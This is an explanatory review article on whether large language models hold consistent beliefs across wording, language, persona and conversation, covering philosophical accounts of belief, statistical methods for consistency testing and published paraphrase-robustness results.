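# Context-dependent beliefs in language models, and whether they should be consistent across contexts

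## What counts as a belief, a context and a conflict

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A chatbot's answer to a factual question can change with the wording, the language, the character a user has told it to play, and what came earlier in the conversation. Some researchers consider these changes a defect and want a model to hold the same beliefs in every context. Others think this is a mistake, because a model that ignored context couldn't play a character or accept a correction.

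Suppose a user asks a model whether the Earth orbits the Sun, and the model says that it does. Another user tells the same model to speak as Aristotle and asks the same question, and the model says that the Earth rests at the centre of the heavens. A third asks in Yoruba how long one orbit takes and gets a wrong figure, though the model gives the right one in English. These examples are invented, but researchers run similar tests. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) casts models as historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and compares claims that people of the figure's era believed with claims that were false even then. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tells a model that it is a "staunch flat-earther" and asks whether the Earth is a round globe.

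The model with the three users appears to have contradicted itself twice. Only the Yoruba answer is a good candidate for a conflict of belief, though calling it one still requires some argument.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), "be" should get the highest probability after "To be or not to". A program then picks one token, adds it to the text, runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can yield "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. A setting called the temperature controls how random it is.

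Any text that is to affect a model's answer must be in its context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at one time. For a chatbot, that text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user may never see, followed by the conversation so far and the newest question. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes an early form of the system prompt, a hidden preface that introduces a conversation between a human and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives a couple of sample questions and answers for the model to continue in the same style. The plain, helpful assistant is therefore also a product of its context, and a tester can change that context but can't remove it to see what the model says without one.

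Context is everything a model receives besides the proposition in question: wording, language, instructions, assigned persona and earlier conversation. The model receives the proposition and context as a single string of tokens, so the tester has to decide which part is which, and can get this wrong.

Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until it predicts the next token well across a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and ratings of the model's replies, to turn what Millière and Buckner call a "hardly useful completion engine" into an assistant. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that pretraining rewards plausible continuations and puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth.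 A model that predicts flat-earth pamphlets as well as astronomy textbooks has learned to produce both. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the activations, the temporary internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text, vary from prompt to prompt. The model produces the astronomer's answer and Aristotle's with the same weights but different activations.

### Belief as behaviour, belief as inner state

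For interpretationists, such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system believes whatever best makes sense of its behaviour on the assumption that it is rational. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, adopt Goldstein and Lederman's formulation, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because an action reveals a belief only to someone who knows what the agent wanted. In an example from Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a programmer notices that Gemini "thinks" the project uses one software tool when it uses another, puts the correction in the prompt, and expects better commands. The programmer doesn't need to examine the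 model's internals to do this. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that interpretationism requires only the right patterns in behaviour as a whole, not any particular internal correlate of a belief.

Predictability alone is too weak a test for belief, though, since a clock is predictable too. Wilder argues in a blog post that one can rationalise any behaviour by ascribing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so ascribing them is meaningful only when they are judged against what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances.

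Smolin and Wilder turned the idea into an experiment. They put 16 different prompts to each model about every case in three areas, with 500 cases in each area: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Behind the 16 answers to a case they supposed a single number z between 0 and 1, the latent belief, and they supposed that the chance of a "yes" decision rises with it:

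logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0.

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z), and α and β are specific to each prompt. If the supposition is right, we should be able to estimate z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. For the strongest models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The prompts varied the kind of question and the stakes, but not the language or persona. The result therefore supports a single belief within one ordinary context, but it is little evidence about the Aristotle example.

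Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief that p is an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal part in what the system does. Millière and Buckner use grammar to show how one might check for a representation. The experimenter uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information. The experimenter then erases the information, and if the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model had been using it. To count as a representation, the state must also be capable of being wrong. Even then it may not be a belief, since a mind can represent what it merely imagines. Hofweber and colleagues, in *Are language models rational?* (2024), identify truth as the standard of correctness specific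 to belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Herrmann and Levinstein, proposes conditions that an internal state would have to meet to count as a belief.

The two views differ on how to explain a model whose answers change. If no single set of beliefs predicts the answers, an interpretationist has to conclude that the model has no settled belief on the matter, or that there is more than one believer. A representationalist can say that one internal state stays the same while the answers vary, and that an answer that doesn't match this state is a performance, a lie, or an error in putting the belief into words.

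Goldstein and Levinstein call instability across prompts "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies. One is that each session may produce a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poetry. The other is that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind every session, and some of the answers are insincere. They think representationalism faces the difficulty too, because a state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not the next has a weak claim to be a belief. On either view, having a belief requires some consistency. A model whose answers about the Sun varied without any pattern would have no beliefs about it, rather than conflicting ones.

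### Shanahan's doubt

In 2022 Shanahan regarded talk of what a language model believes as convenient shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. The remark about the phone is harmless because nobody takes it seriously, but he considered the shorthand riskier for language models because their output is so human. In his example, Alice asks Bob, and then a chatbot, which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob can consult a book, ask someone who knows, or go and look. The model at the core of the chatbot encodes at most a fact about words, that "Burundi" is likely to come next, just as the fact that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is about words and not stars.

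Shanahan does not rely on the cruder argument that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Millière and Buckner call that argument the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. The later note *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) disclaims any view of what models ultimately are and addresses only when the word "belief" is apt. For Shanahan, the word applies most naturally to a creature that finds something out and acts differently as a result, like someone who walks over to see whether a pot is full of water. The bare model is furthest from that case, a chatbot is somewhat nearer, and systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or steer a robot are nearer still.

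By that measure, the case for caution has weakened since 2022. The coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss test their code and revise it when the plan fails, which is fairly close to looking in the pot.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a term that leaves open whether models really have beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief, roughly, when one can interpret its behaviour as belief, whatever else may be missing. Much work on consistency requires only stated beliefs, meaning what a model says when someone asks it whether a thing is true or how likely it is. Conflicts between stated beliefs matter even if the model doesn't really believe anything, as when a patient gets two different maximum doses for the same drug from one chatbot.

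### When two answers conflict

Two answers conflict when they concern the same proposition, rest on the same evidence, are the same kind of speech act, come from the same believer, and cannot both be right. If any of these conditions fails, the contradiction is only apparent.

| Condition | A pair of answers that fails it |
|---|---|
| Same proposition | In English, a billion is a thousand million; in Spanish, *un billón* is not. |
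| Same evidence | The patient's kidneys are probably healthy; with a bad blood test added to the prompt, they probably are not. |
| Same kind of speech act | The Earth orbits the Sun; the Earth stands still, in a speech the model delivers as Aristotle. |
| Same believer | One company's model expects a bill to pass; another company's model does not. |
| Incompatible answers | The Earth orbits the Sun; the Earth and the Sun both circle their common centre of mass. |

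The conditions can be hard to check, as the first one is in the Yoruba case. Davidson held, in a remark that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, that an interpreter who starts from scratch must work out what a speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time. A wrong figure for the length of the orbit could mean that the model has a different belief in Yoruba, or that it misread the question. Fiction raises a similar doubt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* also asks a wizard from the Harry Potter books whether a winged horse is a living animal. A "yes" might be a false claim about zoology, a true claim about the books, or just a line in character.

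A prompt that tells a model "You are ..." can work as an instruction to play a role or as (false) evidence about what the model is. The two are hard to tell apart, so one has to test which it is. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. With elaborate role-plays from MASK, a test of honesty, a follow-up telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt may really have changed what the model believed about itself. If Gemini had merely been obeying its system prompt, "Pretend you are Qwen" should have had the same effect, but it did not.

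Philosophers also disagree about which entity holds the beliefs. Chalmers favours one tied to the thread of a conversation. On a strict enough version of that view, each conversation has its own believer, so no single believer could hold conflicting beliefs across separate conversations.

Chance complicates the last condition. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 in each of two contexts, one answer sampled from each will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, even though the change of context has no effect. Only a difference between the model's tendencies in the two contexts should count as a conflict, and detecting one requires repeated sampling. The noise can be large. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason in writing before giving a probability, roughly half the variation in answers to the same case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce.

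### Consistency, truth and confidence

A model can be consistent and wrong, for example if it says in every language and every role that the Sun goes round the Earth. But if it gives conflicting answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. A tester without an answer key can therefore know that a model whose answers conflict between two contexts on 20 per cent of such questions has an error rate of at least 10 per cent, averaged over the two contexts. The true rate could be as high as 90 per cent, since the model may be wrong in both contexts on every question where its answers agree.

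Confidence is a separate matter. A model can put the chance of rain at 50 per cent however one asks, or it can be 95 per cent sure of rain under one wording and 95 per cent sure of none under another. A degree of belief expressed as a probability is called a credence, and credences allow the definition to cover choices as well. Smolin and Wilder consider a model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1. Winning pays two units and losing costs one, so the bet is worth taking, on average, at any credence above 1/(2 + 1), or about 33 per cent. The refusal seems to conflict with the model's stated credence, although they allow that risk aversion could excuse such behaviour. These mismatches were much rarer in the most capable models.

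According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street doubt that anyone can measure a model's credences reliably, because the number a model reports varies randomly between samples and the probability of a token is not the probability of a proposition. Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence against the broader form of this doubt. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability predicted the model's other answers more than 90 per cent as well as the full set of responses did. In weak models, it predicted them much less well.

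## How to build a consistency test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its chatbot gives nurses and patients the same facts. A tester writes one prompt as a nurse and another as a patient, both asking whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner. The correct answer is yes in both cases, but the chatbot answers yes to the nurse and no to the patient. This one pair of answers is weak evidence that the chatbot treats nurses and patients differently, because it might have given conflicting answers just as easily if the nurse had asked twice.

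To test a model for consistency, the tester chooses propositions, writes matched pairs of prompts about them, and checks that both prompts in a pair amount to the same question. The tester then samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and compares the score with a baseline.

### Writing questions that really match

The truth of the proposition must stay the same when the context changes. "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin" meets this requirement, but "I should avoid ibuprofen" does not if "I" is a nurse in one prompt and a patient in the other. Questions with several right answers are also a problem. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) gives the example of a public figure with two nationalities. If a model names one country in English and the other in Bulgarian, both answers are correct. The tester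 can avoid this problem by asking whether the person is a citizen of a particular country.

Ignorance is hard to keep out of a consistency test. A model that doesn't know a fact may guess, and its guesses will vary for reasons that have little to do with context. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so a model can fail only by changing its answer.

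A matched pair is two prompts that ask about the same proposition and differ in one feature of context. Strictly speaking, nobody can write one, because an edit that changes the feature also changes the wording. For example, there are many ways to tell a model that a patient is female, and each words the prompt differently. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. The best a tester can do is keep the incidental changes small and measure their effect separately.

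Some tests add a sentence before the question and leave the question itself unchanged. For example, *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) placed "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. It required each added sentence to be on topic, have no bearing on the answer, and do more than restate the question.

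Rewording a question carries a greater risk of changing its meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model write paraphrases and discarded those that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second program checked that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the two questions matched in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. That is good, but it leaves up to 8 per cent of the pairs in doubt, so conflicting answers on 5 per cent of such pairs would be little evidence that a model is inconsistent.

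### How many times to ask

Let p be the probability that the chatbot says yes to the nurse, and q the probability that it says yes to the patient. If the tester takes one answer from each, they disagree when the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

P(disagree) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, this is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. But two answers to the nurse disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) = 0.32, and two answers to the patient with probability 2q(1 − q) = 0.42. On average, then, two answers from the same context already disagree 37 per cent of the time. Subtracting this average, which is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), from the disagreement between contexts gives

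(p + q − 2pq) − (p − p² + q − q²) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

Here that is 0.5² = 0.25, so only 25 of the 62 points come from the change of context.

| Yes to nurse | Yes to patient | Disagreement between contexts | Average disagreement within a context | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 62% | 37% | 25 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 95% | 85% | 18.5% | 17.5% | 1 point |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

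In the second row, the context has no effect, but anyone who took only one answer per prompt would think the model was inconsistent. The third row shows that the correction can hide a real effect. Because the excess is a square, a shift of ten percentage points almost disappears, so it is worth reporting the difference p − q as well.

For questions with more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between each answer's probabilities in the two contexts.

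The tester has to estimate p and q from samples. Suppose the chatbot says yes to the nurse in 8 of 10 tries and to the patient in 3 of 10. Squaring the difference gives 25 points again, but this is a little too high, because chance differences between small samples inflate the square. It is better to count how many pairs of answers disagree. If each answer to the nurse is paired with each answer to the patient, 62 of the 100 pairs disagree. Among the answers to the nurse alone, 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, and among the answers to the patient alone, 21 of the 45 do. The average rate within a context is therefore 41 per cent, and the excess between contexts is 62 minus 41, or 21 points. If the contexts don't differ, this estimate will sometimes be negative, and the tester should keep the negative values when averaging over questions.

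Ten samples per question are too few to say much about any single question. If the true probability of a yes is 0.8, the share of yeses has a standard error of about 13 percentage points with ten samples and about 7 with thirty, the number Wu and colleagues took. Ten samples per question can still be enough to roughly estimate the average over several hundred questions.

Many researchers avoid sampling by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) treats this as essential, on the grounds that any remaining variation must come from the model rather than from chance. This approach has three problems. The first is practical, since commercial services still give varying answers at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server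 is. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total, and that order depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together.

The second problem is that the most probable answer may not be typical of the model. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian sports organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. At temperature zero, it answered 1986 every time. At the default temperature, its answers varied by about eight years either way but averaged 1991.7, close to the correct year, 1992. Finally, comparing only the most probable answers can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. On a yes-or-no question, a drop in the probability of "yes" from 51 to 49 per cent counts as a complete reversal, while a drop from 95 to 55 per cent counts as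 no change.

### Measures and their blind spots

The simplest score is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of answers that match. If n answers fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂, and so on, it is

Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / n(n − 1).

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this formula for repeated runs of one prompt, and notes that it is the same as a standard measure of agreement between human raters. When answers are pooled from several contexts, the formula mixes the effect of context with noise, so the tester needs the subtraction above. Some researchers instead report the share of the most common answer, as *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) does, which is easier to read but cruder. If six answers out of ten are "Paris", the share is 0.6 whether the other four are all "Lyon" or name four different cities, but pairwise agreement is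 0.47 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions of answers. If someone tosses a coin to choose between the nurse's prompt and the patient's, then shows you one answer without saying which prompt produced it, the divergence is the average amount by which that answer reduces your uncertainty about the prompt. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives a similar explanation. The divergence runs from 0 bits, when the distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no answer in common. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, it is about 0.19 bits. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, here about 0.44.

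The distance detects shifts that single answers miss, but it is the same whether the patient or the nurse gets the worse answers. It also ignores how far apart two answers are, so 1991 is as different from 1992 as from 1500. Wu and colleagues use another distance that can take similarity of meaning into account. The distance also does not distinguish a conflict from a choice among several true answers. Manev found much larger distances between languages for people's occupations than for countries' capitals, as one would expect when a person can have two occupations. Small samples also inflate the distance, and *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives this bias. With ten yes-or-no answers from each of two identical contexts, and a true probability of one half, the expected divergence is about 0.04 bits rather than zero. The corresponding distance is about 0.2, which could easily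 be mistaken for a real difference between the contexts.

Directional consistency is the share of questions answered correctly in one context that the model also answers correctly in another. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to count the facts that a model gets right in English but wrong in translation. It suits cases where one context is the reference and the others should match it. The result can depend heavily on which context is the reference. Suppose the chatbot gets 80 of 100 facts right for nurses, 60 for patients, and 55 for both. Directional consistency is 55/80, or 69 per cent, from nurse to patient, and 55/60, or 92 per cent, from patient to nurse. The measure excludes questions that the model gets wrong in the reference context. It is also affected by noise. A model with a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly in both contexts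 will appear to lose a tenth of its knowledge if the tester takes only one answer per question in each context.

Developers report accuracy more often than any other measure, but it is a poor guide to consistency because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 52.3 per cent on the original wording and about half a percentage point higher when they took the majority answer across paraphrases, yet the answers to 16 per cent of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

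### Compared with what?

The right baseline depends on what differs within the pair. If the wording differs, the tester can compare the effect of rewording the question with the effect of repeating it unchanged. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this for models that score a robot's progress on an instruction from images of it at work. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten calls with the same instruction. The average across paraphrases was 0.52, far more than chance variation between calls could produce.

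If the feature being tested is something other than wording, repeating the same question is not a sufficient control, because changing the feature also changes the words. The test also needs a paraphrase that leaves the feature unchanged. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 per cent of them. It changed its answer on 14.1 per cent when they only paraphrased one sentence. The difference between the two rates is too small to tell from chance, so the first rate alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

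They found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which two Llama models decided how to handle 100 medical cases. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the writing hesitant, or made it colourful. The models made three decisions per case, which gave 24 combinations of edit, decision and model. To test whether an edit had more effect than chance, they pooled ten answers to the original prompt with ten to the edited one, then split the twenty into two random groups 10,000 times to see what differences chance alone would produce. The edit had more effect than chance in fourteen of the 24 combinations, but in only two of those fourteen could its effect also be distinguished from that of paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the loss of all twelve others. Still, a tester who had checked only against sampling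 noise would have reported many effects that might be due to wording alone.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. On one of the decisions, the smaller Llama changed its answer in 6 per cent of cases when the paraphrase altered 5 per cent of the tokens, and in 14 per cent of cases when the paraphrase altered 60 per cent. For the hospital's test, a fair baseline would be changing "I am a nurse" to "I work as a nurse".

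A baseline this demanding could hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked the method by swapping the patient's gender and then asking whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87 per cent of the time, 84 percentage points more than under paraphrase, so the method can detect a strong effect. They also found a weak effect by measuring the direction of the change as well as its size. When they changed the subject of a biography to a woman, the log-odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" rather than "nurse" fell by about half a unit, though the share of changed answers exceeded the baseline by only 0.7 percentage points. The test could still miss a smaller effect in a sample of 100 cases. It may also miss a real effect if some paraphrases alter the meaning, because the baseline is then too high.

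A rate of change no higher than the baseline doesn't prove that a model is consistent. A model that changes one diagnosis in seven after a harmless rewording has a serious problem, even if the problem is unrelated to gender.

### One number behind sixteen answers

All these measures compare answers to the same question. Smolin and Wilder compared answers to different questions that ought to depend on the same belief. Their 16 prompts for each case included one request for a probability, two for a rating on a five-step scale, and thirteen decisions. One decision was plain, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. The other twelve formed four sets of three, and each set put the same choice in three ways:

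- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Anyone who wants the best result on average should answer all three the same way. The other sets had thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

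The formula given earlier turns the latent belief z into the probability of a yes, using an intercept α and a slope β for each prompt. The formula needs to be simple because, with a flexible enough rule for turning z into answers, one number could encode any pattern, and a good fit would prove nothing. Asking the model for a probability fixes the scale of z, because the reported number should equal z on average.

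Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from most of the 500 cases in an area and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they estimated z from the three direct reports of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the reports. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers and ranked most pairs of cases correctly. They also tried using two latent numbers per case and replacing the formula with a more flexible curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, which is the best evidence in the study that one number is enough.

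A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of question that the fitted formula had never met. For this they used one α and one β for all the framings and put in the threshold τ that each prompt implied:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

They fitted the formula to two of the three framings and predicted the third, then did the same with subject areas, and finally predicted a new framing and a new subject area at once. For the best models, the rankings were still close to perfect, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. An observer could fit the formula without using any bets or any games of Werewolf, and still predict such a model's bets on a new game of Werewolf from some of its other answers about that game. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models when the framing or subject area was new.

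Weak and strong models also differ in the shape of the curve. In a weak model such as Gemma 3 4B, the chance of a yes climbs slowly and unevenly as z rises. In a strong model such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the answer switches from no to yes almost all at once at a certain level of belief. Larger models aren't necessarily more consistent, though. Tsujimura and colleagues measured whether a model keeps to its belief as the context grows, and found that further training on code and mathematics helped but size alone did not. The nine models tested here differ in size, age and training, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these caused the difference in the curves.

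A tester with a limited budget can ask the best models for a single probability, which ranks pairs nearly as well as a full set of answers. It achieves over 90 per cent of the other answers' combined success beyond guessing. For example, if the other answers together ranked 90 per cent of pairs correctly and the reported probability alone ranked 87 per cent correctly, the ratio would be (87 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 92.5 per cent, since guessing gets 50 per cent right. With a weak model, the tester should ask in several ways.

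### A refused bet

Suppose the model from the earlier example puts the probability of kidney disease at 60 per cent, then declines a bet that gains 2 points if the disease is present and loses 1 if it is not. The bet breaks even at a probability of one third, so by the model's own estimate, declining it forgoes an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points.

The formula separates two explanations. One is that the model's threshold is in the right place but its choices are noisy. With a threshold of one third and a slope β of 1, a model whose belief is 60 per cent accepts only 75 per cent of the time. With a slope of 4, it accepts almost 99 per cent of the time. The other explanation is that the choices have little noise but the threshold is in the wrong place. A model that bets only when its belief exceeds 65 per cent will usually refuse at 60 and accept at 80. Asking the same question ten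 times when the model's belief is 60 per cent would help to tell the two apart, since a noisy model would accept on most tries and a model with a misplaced threshold would mostly refuse.

Smolin and Wilder found many displaced thresholds in the weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet. They conclude that even these models can have something like a degree of belief, though not one that they hold as a probability and carry unchanged between tasks. This seems right, but it means that a model can score high for predictability while giving answers that appear to contradict each other, such as "60 per cent" and then "don't bet". The user who receives those answers doesn't benefit from their being predictable.

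### Branches of the same reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also used their method to ask whether a belief belongs to the model or to the instance, meaning the model plus the text in its context window. They took 30 cases in each area and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without settling on a number. They then drew five separate probabilities from each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning clustered together, as expected from the earlier finding that about half the variation was due to reasoning.

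A larger version of the test sampled 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and put all 16 prompts after each one. Answers that followed the same reasoning predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. But even across different reasoning, prediction was usually better than guessing. This suggests that the instances share many beliefs and that reasoning makes their beliefs differ more.

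The tester should let the model reason afresh for each answer, because answers drawn after the same piece of reasoning are not independent. Suppose the tester collects 25 answers, five after each of five pieces of reasoning. If half the variation comes from the reasoning, those 25 answers carry about as much information as eight independent ones, by the usual formula for clustered samples: 25/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 8.3.

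### From decisions to conversation

Every prompt in the study gave the model a complete case file and a question with a short answer, and the model replied once. The study didn't vary language or persona, so its results don't show whether the hospital's chatbot has one belief for nurses and another for patients. To find out, a tester could extend the method by estimating z from some of the chatbot's answers to nurses, then using it to predict the rest of its answers to nurses and its answers to patients. The tester could then measure how much worse the predictions are for patients.

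Consistency is harder to test in open conversation, and Smolin and Wilder leave tasks beyond single decisions to future work. A patient who chats with the bot for an hour never asks it to choose between A and B. The bot selects which facts to mention, and the patient may add symptoms, object, or change the subject. Before scoring anything, the tester would have to extract claims from pages of text, decide which concern the same proposition, and work out whether the patient had supplied new evidence in between. An error in any of these steps can look like a change of belief.

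## Different answers to reworded and reframed questions

Rewording a question is the smallest change of context a tester can make, because the language, the evidence and the supposed speaker all stay the same. The right response still depends on how the question changes. "Does ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin?" and "Are people on warfarin more likely to bleed if they take ibuprofen?" call for the same answer. Asking whether it is false that ibuprofen raises the risk should flip the answer. Asking whether to give a patient ibuprofen turns the question of fact into a decision, which depends on the stakes as well as the facts.

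### Paraphrases

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a test from multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics. Two commercial models each reworded every question, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered the original and both rewordings with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question if Llama was right in all eight orders for only one or two of the three versions. About a third of the roughly 31,600 questions met this condition. A single wrong answer in the eight orders was enough for a version to fail, so this figure is not the share of Llama's answers that rewording changes.

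Choi then measured how much each model's accuracy on a question varied across the three versions. After conversion from Choi's logarithmic scale, the average standard deviation on general knowledge was 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap overstates the small model's inconsistency, because Choi had picked questions on which that model's answers varied. A model can also score as consistent by repeatedly getting a question wrong. In mathematics, Mistral 7B scored as more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B, though it answered 34 per cent of questions correctly and Llama answered 74 per cent.

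In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 school science questions from a set called ARC. Each model also answered paraphrases written by the other, and accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on these. The models may have memorised the published wording, but Navarro Carranza also found that some paraphrases added or dropped information and that some errors seemed to come from the rigid answer format. Results from models this small are weak evidence about the best current ones.

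In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that answer questions about pathology slides showed no detectable loss of accuracy under paraphrase, but 8 to 23 per cent of their answers changed. Faghih and colleagues graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and found that up to 47 per cent of their groups of paraphrases received mixed grades. Some of these changes were between guessing and declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade on the original wording differed from its majority grade 22 per cent of the time. It was right on only 9 per cent of the questions in the original wording and 7 per cent by majority, so changes involving a correct answer can account for at most 16 of those 22 points. At least 6 points must therefore come from moves between a wrong answer and no answer, which suggests ignorance more than conflicting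 beliefs.

Other recent tests found no reliable effect of rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be ruined. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices across 262 checked paraphrases. Answers did vary between runs of the same prompt. With reasoning switched off, MiniMax M3 made both choices in four runs for three quarters of the prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 8 per cent.

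Rewording affects stronger models less, but some rewordings still lower their accuracy. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses puzzles about the order of objects. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but rewriting them completely lowered GPT-5's accuracy by another 11.2 points. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the problems of a 2026 mathematics competition lowered a 375-billion-parameter model's score from 90 to 86.7 per cent, a difference of one problem in thirty that could easily be chance.

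The result also depends on how hard the tester searches for failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but make other models fail, and counts an answer as broken if any of five paraphrases breaks it. Larger models do better on a single paraphrase but still fail this test fairly often, partly because they have five chances to fail. If each paraphrase independently broke 5 per cent of answers, five together would break 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

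### Questions whose answer should flip

A model that answers yes to everything will pass any paraphrase test, so the tester also has to ask about the opposite claim. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, negation lowered agreement in all four models tested this way. For Qwen3.5-27B, agreement was 75 per cent when only the syntax changed and 60 per cent when the new version used negation.

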